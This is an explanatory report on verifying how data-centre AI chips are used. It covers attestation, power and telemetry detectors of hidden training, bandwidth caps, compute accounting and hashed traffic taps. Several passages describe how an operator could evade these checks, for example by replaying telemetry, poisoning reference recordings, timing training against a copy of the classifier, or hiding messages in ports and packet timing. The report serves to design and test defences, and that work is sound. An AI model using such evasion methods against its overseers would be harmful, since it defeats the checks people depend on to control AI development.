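Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data-centre projects of this decade. Their estimates make that look optimistic for the most secure version, in which the manufacturer builds the guarantee processor into the chip. Adding it to all the leading designs might take one to four years, and it might take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips were no longer useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates one to three years for adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers. This retrofit is faster, but an attacker may find it easier to separate from the chip. A monitoring device in a spare server slot could in principle read the GPU's memory, but NVIDIA's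 current confidential computing mode blocks outside devices from doing this, so NVIDIA might have to change the mode to allow it.

### Why trust the chip?

A verifier who accepts an NVIDIA attestation trusts NVIDIA, which designed the chip, created the key, signed the certificate, wrote the firmware and published the reference values. If NVIDIA issued a certificate for a key outside a genuine GPU, or signed firmware that reported false measurements, every check would still succeed. Outsiders also have trouble examining the design. Gu and colleagues had to piece it together from patents, open-source drivers and their own experiments, and still could not determine which of two internal processors performs some of the security tasks.

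Confidential computing also assumes a different opponent: it protects a tenant, who wants a truthful report, against the owner of the machine. In the example, the operator being checked chooses the software, owns the machines and has them in his building for years. NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe it. A cloud customer can reasonably accept that exclusion, but a hostile state might well attempt such an attack. Each GPU has its own key, so an operator who stole one could forge reports for that GPU only, and would have to repeat the work for every other chip he wanted to hide. Researchers have also published a series of security flaws in the major chip makers' TEEs, which the makers have had to correct with updates.

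When rival states verify each other's claims, one problem is that a chip may have been altered before it reached the data centre. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of hardware Trojans, which are hidden malicious changes to a circuit, mainly in design and manufacturing. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of checking a chip at these stages and finds that none gives sufficient protection on its own. Cankaya and colleagues highlight three attacks from that survey, none of which a software update can repair: a malicious circuit block bought from another company, a change to the chemical doping that makes transistors work, and a different chip swapped into the package.

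One check cannot cover all three. Reviewing the design may expose a bad circuit block, but it can't reveal what a factory did later. Inspectors can strip a finished chip layer by layer and photograph it, which would expose a swapped chip but could miss altered doping, because that can leave the visible shapes unchanged. Stripping also destroys the chip, so inspectors have to work with samples. If somebody had tampered with 1% of the example site's GPUs, inspectors would need to take apart about 300 at random for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,000 bad ones. They would then have to recognise the change. Baker and colleagues mention chips with up to 100 layers and features a few nanometres wide. They add that the design itself might contain a backdoor, which a perfect match between chip and design would not reveal.

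Ilhan and colleagues recommend that neutral third parties carry out several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the most critical chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes other options for rival states, such as building trust in an existing design, developing a new one together or using redundant designs. With redundant designs, each side could supply its own processor and accept a result only if both processors produced it. Cankaya and colleagues instead describe a traffic-recording device that doesn't require either side to trust any individual processor.

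Attestation can still be useful in less hostile settings. Companies already rely on it to protect their data from cloud providers, and Petrie and Aarne think that trusted intermediaries such as cloud providers could verify the use of AI chips for a domestic regulator. According to the Trusted Computing Group, an unexplained hash no longer offers any assurance when a state compels a cloud provider to install compromised software. An American regulator checking an American operator could reasonably accept NVIDIA's signatures, because NVIDIA would risk a great deal by forging them and gain little. The operator probably couldn't extract keys from thousands of chips without anyone noticing. It would have easier ways to train a model in secret, such as using GPUs it had never enrolled or training between checks.

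## What can power, bandwidth and telemetry show?

A GPU that trains a model between two attestation checks still draws electricity and exchanges data with other GPUs. A verifier can measure both from outside the chip, without relying on NVIDIA's keys. Researchers have used such measurements to recognise training and to estimate how much computing a machine did. Others propose capping the data that GPUs can exchange, so that a large training run would take too long to be worth attempting.

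### Recognising training

Each training step ends with the update, in which the GPUs adjust the weights. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the power draw drops briefly before the next step. Inference has neither a backward pass nor an update.

The easiest data to collect are telemetry, the readings a GPU reports about itself. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine of these readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They built a classifier from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, covering training, inference and other work such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training.

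Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and rebuilding the classifier to detect them. The classifier still caught an average of 95.2% of cases with a type of disguise it hadn't been trained on. It did worse when the cheat knew how it worked. In one attack, the cheat ran a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%. Attacks of this kind escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After Rahman and Tajdari rebuilt the classifier again, it caught only 43–87% of the variants it hadn't been trained on.

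An operator may not need to disguise training as inference, because his own software reads the telemetry. He could record the readings from a week of real inference and replay them while he trains a model. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that future hardware will protect the readings from tampering.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, removed this assumption by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200. The verifier would own the probe, so the operator could disguise a workload only by changing what the GPU does. They found that training was easiest to recognise from its update phase. They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The hardest to detect was diluted LoRA (low-rank adaptation), in which the operator fine-tunes only a small set of added weights and runs stretches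 of inference between updates. This method would probably be too restrictive for training a large new model from scratch.

Both of these classifiers learn from examples of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded only the permitted work and built a detector that flags anything that looks different. Kimpson then hid 188 bursts of training, between five seconds and four minutes long, among periods of inference. The detector caught all of them, typically within three seconds.

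| Test | What it measured | Main result | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The GPU's own telemetry, on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives | Caught 43–87% of new disguises by a cheat who knew the classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current drawn by one H200, in 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of five seconds | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | Caught 48–88% of diluted LoRA, or at least 98% with an extra rule for spotting the update |
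| Kimpson | Current drawn by one H200 over 23.4 hours | All 188 hidden bursts caught, one false alarm in 8.8 hours | Missed hidden training after training got into its reference recordings |

These are good results for single machines, but the example site has 100,000 GPUs. A false-positive rate of 3% would wrongly flag about 3,000 GPUs at any moment, more than the 2,000 that a serious hidden job might use. One false alarm per 8.8 hours on each GPU would add up to about eight million in a month. The rate during inference could be much higher, since Kimpson's GPU ran inference for less than half an hour of the 8.8 hours and was otherwise idle.

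The verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of GPUs that trigger alarms together, as they would in a large training run. This would remove random false alarms, but not those with a common cause. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of his reference recordings, the detector flagged all prompt reading as undeclared. A new model or new serving software could also set off alarms across the whole site, and the verifier would have to make new recordings.

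The operator can also cheat during those recordings, because it controls the GPU while the verifier makes them. Kimpson's detector sets its alarm threshold from 340 recorded windows of five seconds each. He found that adding 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, was enough to make the detector miss a training job running alongside inference. The detector raised no extra false alarms that might have alerted the verifier. Testing it with ordinary training wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because it still detected ordinary training more than 99% of the time.

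### Limiting the data between GPUs

To train a large model, a developer usually puts copies of it on many groups of GPUs, or pods, and gives each pod different examples. After every step, the pods average their gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight. There is one gradient per weight, so each pod sends and receives about as much data as the model contains. During inference, each pod only has to receive prompts and return answers.

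*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares the bandwidth needed for training and inference with Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained mostly in pods of 128 GPUs. During training, each pod would exchange 812 GB of gradients in each direction every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB per second. Inference would need at most about 85 KB per second to carry text, 1.5 million times less.

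Developers can narrow this gap with DiLoCo, a method in which each pod trains alone for hundreds of steps before the pods combine their results, and with compression, which can shrink what they exchange. Scher and Thiergart assume that the two together reduce the traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 MB per second. They suggest capping each pod at 1 megabit per second (125 KB per second), which would still make such a run about 100 times slower. Loading the model into a pod under that cap would take 75 days, so the operator would need occasional periods of faster transfer.

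Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea on two servers with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs each. They trained two small language models across both servers as the forbidden work, and generated text, images and video as the permitted work. Training sent 2 to 3 GB per second between the servers, while text generation averaged about 10 KB per second. Of the permitted work, image generation came closest to their proposed limit of 1 MB per second, peaking at around 700 KB per second.

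They also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, combining results only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange still produced a spike of 150 to 200 MB per second, which their monitor easily detected.

Detecting a traffic spike doesn't show that a bandwidth limit would make training impractical. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report no measured slowdown and only estimate that reasonable limits would slow training by roughly 100 times. Their traffic figures allow a rough check. Ordinary training averaged 2 GB per second, 2,000 times the proposed limit. DiLoCo moved a hundredth as much data, so if the run took about as long, it averaged 20 MB per second and a hard cap would slow it only about 20-fold. Compressing the exchanges by another factor of 100 could bring this small run under the cap, although the compression results that Scher and Thiergart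 cite come from fine-tuning.

The prototype has a more basic weakness. It is software running on the prover's own machines, so the prover could make it report lower traffic. In a real deployment, the verifier would have to control the network equipment and make sure that no other link existed. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, because a covert wireless link about as fast as a 5G phone's might be enough for a pod to join a distributed training run.

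### Lucid's traffic-shaping design

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* combines a bandwidth cap with two other restrictions. The design limits each pod to the memory needed to serve the largest permitted model. It also sends each incoming request to a random pod, so an operator can't reliably pass intermediate results from one chosen pod to the next.

Lucid's example is a pod of 72 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs with 13.5 TB of fast memory, serving a model of 6 trillion weights. Suppose the operator wants to train a model ten times larger. Besides the weights, training has to store gradients and other working data, so even a memory-efficient method would need about 480 TB, the memory of 36 pods. Those pods would have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and DiLoCo doesn't reduce traffic inside a single copy of the model.

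Each pod could receive and send at most 1 gigabit per second, averaged over a minute. Lucid estimates that training the larger model would then take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, the total would rise from 69 million GPU-hours to about 26 billion. A site with 100,000 of these GPUs would need 30 years instead of one month.

Lucid has not yet built the design, and it used an AI research tool to generate the penalty estimates. They depend heavily on the design's details. With a cap of 10 gigabits per second, every estimated penalty would be ten times smaller. If the operator could choose which pods sit behind which router, the penalty might fall to about 25-fold, so Lucid wants auditors to control these assignments and reshuffle them regularly.

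The 350-fold penalty also applies only to models too large for one pod, and the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier sections would fit easily. Lucid leaves such models out of its estimates but predicts that the cap would stop pods from training them together efficiently. That may overestimate the cap's effect. Suppose the operator at the example site used 100 pods of 72 GPUs, about 7% of the site, and let each pod train alone for two hours between exchanges. At 1 gigabit per second, sending 140 GB of weights takes about 19 minutes. Random routing would hardly interfere, because every pod needs the same averaged result. The run would take about 29 days instead of 25, still within the month. It is less certain that the resulting model would be any good, because the largest public runs of this kind that Lucid mentions trained models with about 10 billion parameters.

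Much of the computation in reinforcement learning can be inference, so a bandwidth limit might not prevent it either. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave this question open.

### Adding up the month's computing

Compute accounting could catch a hidden run without recognising it, if the declared work leaves too little capacity for anything else. Suppose the operator names his model, and it uses 37 billion weights per token instead of the 50 billion assumed so far:

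- Each generated token takes 2 × 37 billion = 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP.
- At 2,000 tokens per second, each GPU does 1.48 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 15% of its peak.
- Over 30 days, the site does 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP out of a possible 2.6 × 10^26.
- A hidden training run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 4% of the month's peak capacity.

The unexplained 85% could fit that run 22 times, but an honest operator would have a similar gap, so it isn't evidence of cheating. To generate a token, a GPU reads the necessary weights from memory and does only one multiplication and one addition with each. A Hopper GPU can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If each weight is one byte, the GPU has to work on about 150 conversations at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. It must also read each conversation's stored data separately, so adding more conversations helps only up to a point.

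A GPU can use more of its peak speed when reading a prompt than when generating text, because it can process many of the prompt's tokens together. Lucid's estimates for a busy pod assume 50% of peak speed when reading prompts, while its figures for generating text imply about 11%. The example operator's 15% is therefore unremarkable. He should declare his prompts too, since each prompt token takes about as much arithmetic as a generated one. With three prompt tokens for every generated token, the explained share would rise from 15% to 59%.

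#### Counting hours

Peak FLOP are a poor guide to what the site could have done, so the accounting also has to measure time. At 40% utilisation, the hidden run would take 6.9 million GPU-hours, almost 10% of the site's 72 million, although its computation is only 4% of the site's peak FLOP capacity.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to use external sensors for compute accounting. In the simplest, the verifier puts an electricity meter on each server's power supply, counts the hours in which the GPUs were active, and assumes that the declared work ran efficiently:

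Hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × best achievable utilisation)

The declared inference explains every GPU-hour if nobody could serve this model at more than 15% of peak. If a good engineer could reach 18%, it explains only 82% of the hours, and the remaining 13 million GPU-hours are enough for nearly two hidden runs. The verifier therefore needs a precise figure for the best achievable utilisation, which Baker and colleagues say ranges from less than 1% to around 90% across workloads and machines. Weather also has a small effect, as Meta saw when its training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

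An honest operator with mediocre software would also fail this test. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help the operator reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps for a fee, since the operator would save on electricity.

#### Estimating operations from power

A verifier could instead try to estimate FLOP from electricity use, but the energy per operation varies widely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* measured 19.5 picojoules on an A100 for an energy-intensive 32-bit operation and 0.79 picojoules for an 8-bit operation on zeros. Even when the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the energy per operation can vary by a factor of two depending on the data.

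A cheat can exploit this uncertainty. He runs the declared work as cheaply as possible and spends the saved energy on hidden work. The paper gives a formula for the most hidden work that the meter can't exclude, as a share of the machine's capacity:

β = the smaller of (s × h + b) and (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. The term s × h is the slack from not knowing how much energy that work uses, and b is the slack from not knowing how much power the idle machine draws. The second expression is the machine time left over, where γ is how much faster the hidden work's number format runs. The A100 measurements give s ≈ 2.1, b ≈ 0.26 and γ = 2.

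The worst case over all values of h is 1.16 times the machine's capacity, which is possible because the hidden work can use a faster format. This is an upper bound, and there may be no cheat that can reach it. In a test, the researchers hid work worth 0.41 of the machine's capacity while drawing the same total energy as an honest run. If the A100 figures carried over to the example site, where h is 0.15, the bound would be 0.58 of capacity, or 15 times the hidden run.

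The verifier can lower the worst case to 0.059 under much stricter conditions. It has to re-run the declared work, know the GPU's clock speed and idle power, and assume that the hidden work uses as much energy as the AI workloads the researchers measured. Nobody yet has a deployable way to read the clock speed without trusting the operator. Even under these conditions, the bound at the example site would be about 0.043, just enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

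#### Matching signatures and memory

The third method described by Baker and colleagues counts only the GPU-hours in which the physical signals match the declared work. Kimpson's detector is an early version of this check. Such a check would catch an operator who served customers faster than expected and used the time saved for training. It would fail if the operator could make training look like inference, or finish the declared work in fewer hours without changing its physical signals.

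GPU time can also mislead when two jobs share a GPU, because the hours look full whether one job is running or two, so the verifier also has to account for memory. Conventional training takes about 16 bytes per weight, so training a copy of the 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.1 TB. Spread over a pod of 72 GPUs, that is about 16 GB per GPU, a fifth of the memory on an 80 GB chip. An operator could make the copy less conspicuous by spreading it over more GPUs, but those GPUs would then have to exchange more data. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing and memory tests for cases where the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor the computer that controls it.

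### Claims that physical evidence can support

Physical evidence works best for claims that leave a wide margin for error. If the operator said 20,000 GPUs were off all month, guarded power meters could confirm it. Bandwidth caps and size-restricted pods could support a claim that nobody at the site trained a model ten times larger than those it serves, once somebody has built the system and tested it against serious attacks. A claim that the site ran only inference is much harder to support, because a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP is smaller than the likely errors in the accounting.

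An alarm is also limited evidence of a violation, because Kimpson's detector responds to any undeclared work, including scientific computing. It flagged a training run that discarded every update as readily as a real one. The verifier would have to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate.

None of these methods can reliably show which model ran. In *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a verifier given only the power patterns of Llama models in training also detected the training of Qwen, a different family. This is useful for detecting training in general, but it also shows that different models can have similar power patterns. Two fine-tuned versions of one model are even harder to tell apart, because they run the same sequence of operations with slightly different numbers. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical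 signals, so a more sensitive sensor might identify a model. But a prover would have good reason to refuse such a sensor, since it might also expose the model's weights.

The purpose of the work is even harder to determine from these measurements, because the GPUs do the same arithmetic whether a model generates text for a customer or for its successor's training set. To tell the two uses apart, a verifier would need evidence about the text and where it went.

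## How are hashed traffic records made?

The example site receives every prompt and sends every answer over network cables. A copy of that traffic would expose the operator's secrets, so Cankaya and colleagues propose fitting the cables with a device that sends the verifier only hashes of the traffic.

The Secure Gateway Device combines a network tap with an active warden, which rewrites passing traffic to destroy hidden messages. The warden is necessary because an operator could smuggle out the results of a secret job by hiding them in the addressing details of each message or in the exact time it is sent. Neither would change the hash of the text.

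### Where the device sits

Engineers call the traffic between a data centre and the outside world north-south traffic, and the traffic between the machines inside it east-west traffic. The Secure Gateway Device sits on the north-south links. A customer's request usually arrives encrypted, and a gateway at the entrance decrypts it. The device is directly behind this gateway, so it can read the request before the internal network carries it to a GPU. The answer takes the same route in reverse. This setup assumes that no other link leads out of the building.

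A large site would probably have many of these devices, perhaps one per pod of GPUs, because a single one would need a lot of memory to track every open connection.

Some data centres encrypt their internal traffic. The device then hashes the encrypted data, and the operator stores the keys with the records. The operator can't do this if the keys are managed by a trusted execution environment, which is designed to hide them from him. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* suggests either leaving the tapped links unencrypted or building a more complex tap that takes part in the encrypted connection. An operator who uses confidential computing may therefore have to give up some of its protection to produce usable traffic records. This problem is limited for now, because most frontier AI hardware still runs without internal encryption.

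### From packet to hash

Computers send data in packets. A packet's payload is its content, and its headers hold the addresses, sequence numbers and other details the network needs to deliver it. On the Ethernet links common in data centres, each packet travels inside a frame. When a GPU at the example site produces a token for a chatbot user, the server can put that one token in a message of about 200 bytes and send it in its own frame.

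The warden starts with the headers, where port numbers can carry hidden messages. Computers use port numbers to tell their connections apart, and the machine that opens a connection can choose its own port fairly freely. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of an outside client that uses port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1, which sends about 10 MB a day at 1,000 connections per second. A machine inside the data centre typically has 28,232 ports to choose from when it opens a connection, enough to hide almost 15 bits each time. The warden replaces the chosen port with a random one and keeps a table so that it can restore the original number on the replies.

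The warden treats sequence numbers in a similar way. TCP, the protocol that puts packets back in order, starts counting at a number the sender picks. The warden replaces that number with a random one, shifts the sequence numbers of all later packets in that direction by the same amount, and shifts the acknowledgements back. This takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection. The warden uses a random number rather than a fixed rule because an attacker who can predict sequence numbers can break into a connection. It also replaces padding, the filler that brings a short packet up to the minimum length, with zeros.

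The warden next re-times the packets, because the operator could hide a message by sending a packet slightly early for a 0 and slightly late for a 1, or by varying some property of the light in the fibre that the tap doesn't record. The warden stores incoming packets in a buffer and sends them out as fresh signals on a fixed schedule. The operator controls all the connections, so it could also encode a message in the order in which their packets leave. To prevent this, the design gives each connection a fixed place in the queue and a fixed number of packets per time window. A window of 10 milliseconds would add little to the roughly 30 milliseconds that the GPU needs for each token. The operator could still hide some information, mostly in the wording of the answers.

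Then a hash processor computes the hash. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that develops taps for AI verification, says in *Network Traffic Hashing* that "hashing all network traffic" could mean hashing the entire packet as it appears on the wire, the Ethernet frame with its header, the payload alone, or content that the device has first reassembled from several packets. Cankaya and colleagues hash only the payloads, because operators rarely keep packet headers for long, and if a single random number from a header is missing, nobody can reproduce the hash. They say that storing the headers as well would roughly triple the storage needed.

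The tap sends only the hash to the verifier, over a separate fibre. In Cankaya's later working paper, the tap doesn't attach a timestamp, because the last digits of a very precise time could carry a hidden message. Both parties instead record when the hash arrives. The operator stores the payload and adds an entry to his manifest. He could also give the verifier a coarser manifest that labels, for example, one range of hashes as a chatbot's answer and the next as a file download. The verifier would then know what kind of object to challenge without knowing its contents.

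### Doing without a jointly trusted chip

Cankaya points out in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that the taps are a critical point of failure for both parties. An operator who controls the hash processor can send hashes of invented traffic, and a verifier who controls it can make it send stolen model weights instead of hashes. A chip that both sides trust would solve this, but rival states would struggle to agree on one.

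The Secure Gateway Device uses passive optical splitters to avoid this problem. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses two glass fibres so that part of the light crosses from one into the other. Anyone connected to the second fibre receives an exact copy of the signal. A splitter contains no chip and no software, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, prevent the party receiving the copy from sending anything back.

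Suppose the verifier supplies the hash processor. A splitter on the processor's output gives the operator a copy of every hash sent to the verifier. The operator has the original traffic, so he can compute the same hashes and detect if the processor sends anything else. The processor could still leak information through the timing of the hashes or through subtle changes in the light. To prevent this, the hashes pass through a re-timing stage that the operator controls, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back. The operator could alter the hashes at this stage, so a second splitter sends a copy of that stage's output back to the verifier's processor for comparison.

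The same method protects the customers' traffic. A warden that can rewrite headers could in principle also rewrite answers or tamper with incoming training data. Splitters before and after the warden let the operator check that it has changed only what it should.

The random numbers for the headers need a different solution, because whoever chose them could use them to send a message. The two parties therefore generate them together:

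1. The operator and the verifier each pick a number in secret and commit to it, for example by exchanging hashes.
2. Both reveal their numbers, and each checks the other's against the commitment.
3. They combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the operator picked 0110 and the verifier 1011, the result is 1101.

Neither side can steer the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's number. The result is random as long as at least one of them picked at random. A party that dislikes the outcome can refuse to reveal its number, but the other side would notice. Real numbers would be much longer than four bits, since anyone could work out a four-bit number from its commitment by guessing. The parties prepare long lists of results in advance and the warden uses them in order, so no packet has to wait for a coin flip. Both sides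 know which value comes next and can check through their splitters that the warden used it.

Each side still has to trust its own processors. Cankaya and colleagues favour field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the owner configures after manufacture, because someone who tampers with the chip in the factory can't know what circuit it will contain.

### How much traffic goes into one hash

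The parties must agree on how many frames the device combines into one hash, which Cankaya and colleagues call the hashing boundary. In their example, the boundary is 150 frames and each token has its own frame. The site generates an answer of 120 tokens, followed by one of 70. The first hash covers the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The second hash covers the remaining 40 tokens and the 110 frames that follow.

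If the verifier challenges the first hash, the operator must produce both prompts and both answers, and its records must show that the hash stops after token 30 of the second answer. A separate facility then reruns the prompts, rebuilds the 150 frames and hashes them.

Smaller groups mean more hashes to store but less work per challenge. With one hash for an entire month, the verifier would have almost nothing to store but would have to recompute the month's work to check it. With groups of 150 frames, the example site would produce about 1.3 million hashes per second. A month of hashes would take up about 111 TB, which would fit on four large hard disks.

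At a real site, frames from different answers would be interleaved. If each token takes 30 milliseconds, the example site has about six million answers in progress at any moment, so 150 consecutive frames could belong to 150 different users. A challenge to one hash would then involve 150 prompts and a fragment of each answer. The device could avoid this by grouping frames by connection, but this would require more complicated circuits. Cankaya prefers a very simple tap that does not track where messages begin or end, and lists how best to group packets as an open question.

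#### Protection against guessing

Group size also affects how well the hashes protect the operator's secrets. A language model's vocabulary has around 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token in a standard message, the verifier could hash the message with every possible token, put the results in a table, and look up each recorded hash to read the site's entire output.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how many tokens a hash must cover to prevent such a dictionary attack. They assume the attacker's chip is as fast as a Bitcoin-mining chip, which computes about 2 × 10^14 hashes per second, or 5.2 × 10^20 in a month. There are (2 × 10^5)^n possible sequences of n tokens, so in a month one chip could try every sequence of up to 3.9 tokens, and 1,000 chips would raise this limit only to 4.5.

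But most sequences of tokens are gibberish, and the attacker can skip them. If only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, one chip can try every sequence of almost seven tokens in a month. Cankaya and colleagues conclude that each message could contain at least ten tokens, so the user would see text appear in small bursts.

Ten tokens may be too few. An attacker with a good language model could rank the likely continuations, and if the right token was always among the top 100, there would be only 10^20 sequences of ten tokens, which the same chip could try in six days. Cankaya and colleagues' other remedy, hashing 100 frames together, is safer. Even with one token per frame and 100 candidates for each, an attacker would face 10^200 possibilities.

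Unpredictable details in the message, such as an exact timestamp, also prevent guessing if the verifier doesn't know them. However, the operator chooses these details and could use them to hide data.

### Storing the records

Somebody has to keep all this data for as long as the verifier may ask for it. Cankaya and colleagues estimated the storage for a site with 100,000 GPUs, on the deliberately wasteful assumption that every token has its own message, its own frame and its own hash:

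- Tokens per second: 100,000 × 2,000 = 2 × 10^8
- Frames per year: 2 × 10^8 × 31,536,000 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15
- Hashes, at 32 bytes each: about 2.0 × 10^17 bytes, or 200 PB, for the verifier
- Plaintext, at 200 bytes each: about 1.26 × 10^18 bytes, or 1,260 PB, for the prover

A 28 TB hard disk costs about €500, so storing a year of plaintext takes 45,000 disks and costs roughly €22.5 million. Disks for the hashes would cost another €3.6 million. The 30 days in the operator's claim produce about 104 PB of plaintext, which needs less than €2 million of disks. These figures leave out backup copies, servers and electricity, and a treaty that required records for five years would need five times as many disks. A year's disks cost around half a per cent as much as such a data centre, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $9.3 billion for xAI's 200,000-GPU Colossus 1.

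Real storage needs should be far lower. A frame can hold 1,500 bytes, or seven of these messages, and a message can hold many tokens. Most of the 200 bytes are packaging that hardly changes between messages. The token itself needs less than three bytes, so a year of bare tokens would take about 19 PB before compression. If the operator stored only the tokens, it would have to rebuild the exact packaging when the verifier challenges a hash, because one wrong character changes the hash. Hashing frames in groups of 150 would also cut the verifier's storage from 200 PB to 1.3 PB.

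The estimate is an upper bound only for text answers. Cankaya and colleagues treat prompts as negligible, arguing that answers take ten times the space even if prompts contain 20 times as many tokens. But at a typical four characters per token, prompts that long would add 40% to the plaintext. In Cankaya's experiments on H100 GPUs, a fast image generator produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as a language model, before counting the packaging around each token.

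### Taps on the links inside

At 200 bytes per token, the example site's answers total 40 GB per second, or 320 gigabits per second. Half a dozen ordinary data-centre links could carry this. A mid-range FPGA costing about $4,000 could hash it with twelve hashing circuits, which would use about 13% of the chip. The links between the GPUs are much faster. Cankaya compared taps at different places in the network, using a unit of 256 Hopper GPUs as the reference.

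| Tapped links | Bandwidth to cover per 256 GPUs | What the traffic contains | What a tap could record | Cost as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-south | About 0.8 gigabits per second | Prompts, answers, commands, files | Hashes of everything | Less than 0.01% |
| East-west, to storage | About 3,000 gigabits per second | Model weights, training data, saved copies of a model in training | Hashes of everything | 0.3–0.5% |
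| East-west, between GPUs | About 205,000 gigabits per second | Gradients and other intermediate results | Random samples | 0.2–1.5% |

Cankaya's north-south estimate leaves a large margin by assuming that a site of 200,000 GPUs has 100 times as much outside traffic as its answers require. The parts still cost only $885,000, about 0.01% of the cost of Colossus 1. That margin may be necessary, because he had no data on what else crosses the boundary of an AI data centre. Guarding the taps and making them reliable would cost extra. Reliability matters because the site can't serve anyone if the north-south device fails. At Cankaya's assumed price of $2 per million tokens, a day-long outage would cost the example operator about $35 million.

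North-south taps record the text, so they are the most useful for checking what a job was for. East-west taps can record evidence that never leaves the building. Once someone checked the hashes, a tap on the storage network would show that the site had loaded an undeclared model. A tap between pods could record gradients, which are the clearest sign of a large training run.

Re-timing all this internal traffic would slow the GPUs down, so Cankaya would use only passive splitters there. His design puts one on every link between pods and connects them all to an optical switch, which picks one link at a time at random. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would leave about 20 gigabits per second for a single FPGA to process, at a cost of about $25,000 per 256 GPUs. The operator can't know which link the switch will pick next, and even one captured gradient can identify a particular step of a training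 run. The operator can't store all the internal traffic to answer challenges, so either the taps would have to keep the sampled data or the operator would have to recreate it exactly, which Cankaya considers more speculative.

Splitters also weaken the signal they copy. Diverting a tenth of the light reduces the live link's signal by about half a decibel. Cankaya calculates that links between pods can usually tolerate this loss, but those using the cheaper type of fibre common within pods mostly can't. Measurements from Meta's data centres show that many links already receive much less light than others, so even a small loss would make failures more frequent. Amodo is studying whether splitters work at these speeds under realistic conditions, according to Cankaya's working paper.

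Copper cables are harder to tap, because nobody can passively split an electrical signal at these speeds. NVIDIA connects the 72 GPUs in some of its current racks with copper, and a tap there would need a chip vendor's cooperation and at least a year of preparation. NVIDIA also plans racks with 576 GPUs. Cankaya expects that one of these could train what now counts as a frontier model without sending any gradients over a link that a splitter could tap.

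Supply might also limit east-west taps. Cankaya estimates that covering the 100 million H100-equivalents expected worldwide by 2027 would take about 390,000 optical switches. The industry made around 10,000 in 2023, and forecasters expect just over 50,000 a year by 2029. He therefore proposes installing the north-south taps first, then the storage taps within about a year, and the taps between GPUs over several years.

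### What already exists

Stock exchanges have used similar equipment for years. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, installed 60 FPGA-based devices from Arista in Frankfurt to copy, timestamp and store the traffic on its trading network. EU financial rules require this kind of timestamped evidence, and some traders have good reason to hide what they did. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2013 case in which the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission ordered the trading firm Panther and its principal to pay $2.8 million for spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them.

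These precedents show that FPGA taps can keep up with fast links and produce records that regulators rely on. But an exchange owns its network and can read the traffic it records, so the precedents don't settle the question of trust. Active wardens have had the same limitation. The most advanced one Cankaya knows of is a network switch that researchers at Rice University reprogrammed to remove hidden messages, and its design depends on everyone trusting whoever runs the switch. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require a warden built directly into the circuits of an FPGA, but nobody has made one yet.

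The Secure Gateway Device is still a design and has not been demonstrated in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues ran a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, about 8,000 times too slow for the example site, although commercial packet-processing software is far faster. For a first demonstration, they suggest one inference server, one FPGA-based device and one server for checking the records. They expect this to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Open practical questions include how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and how a processor can raise an alarm that the other side can't suppress.

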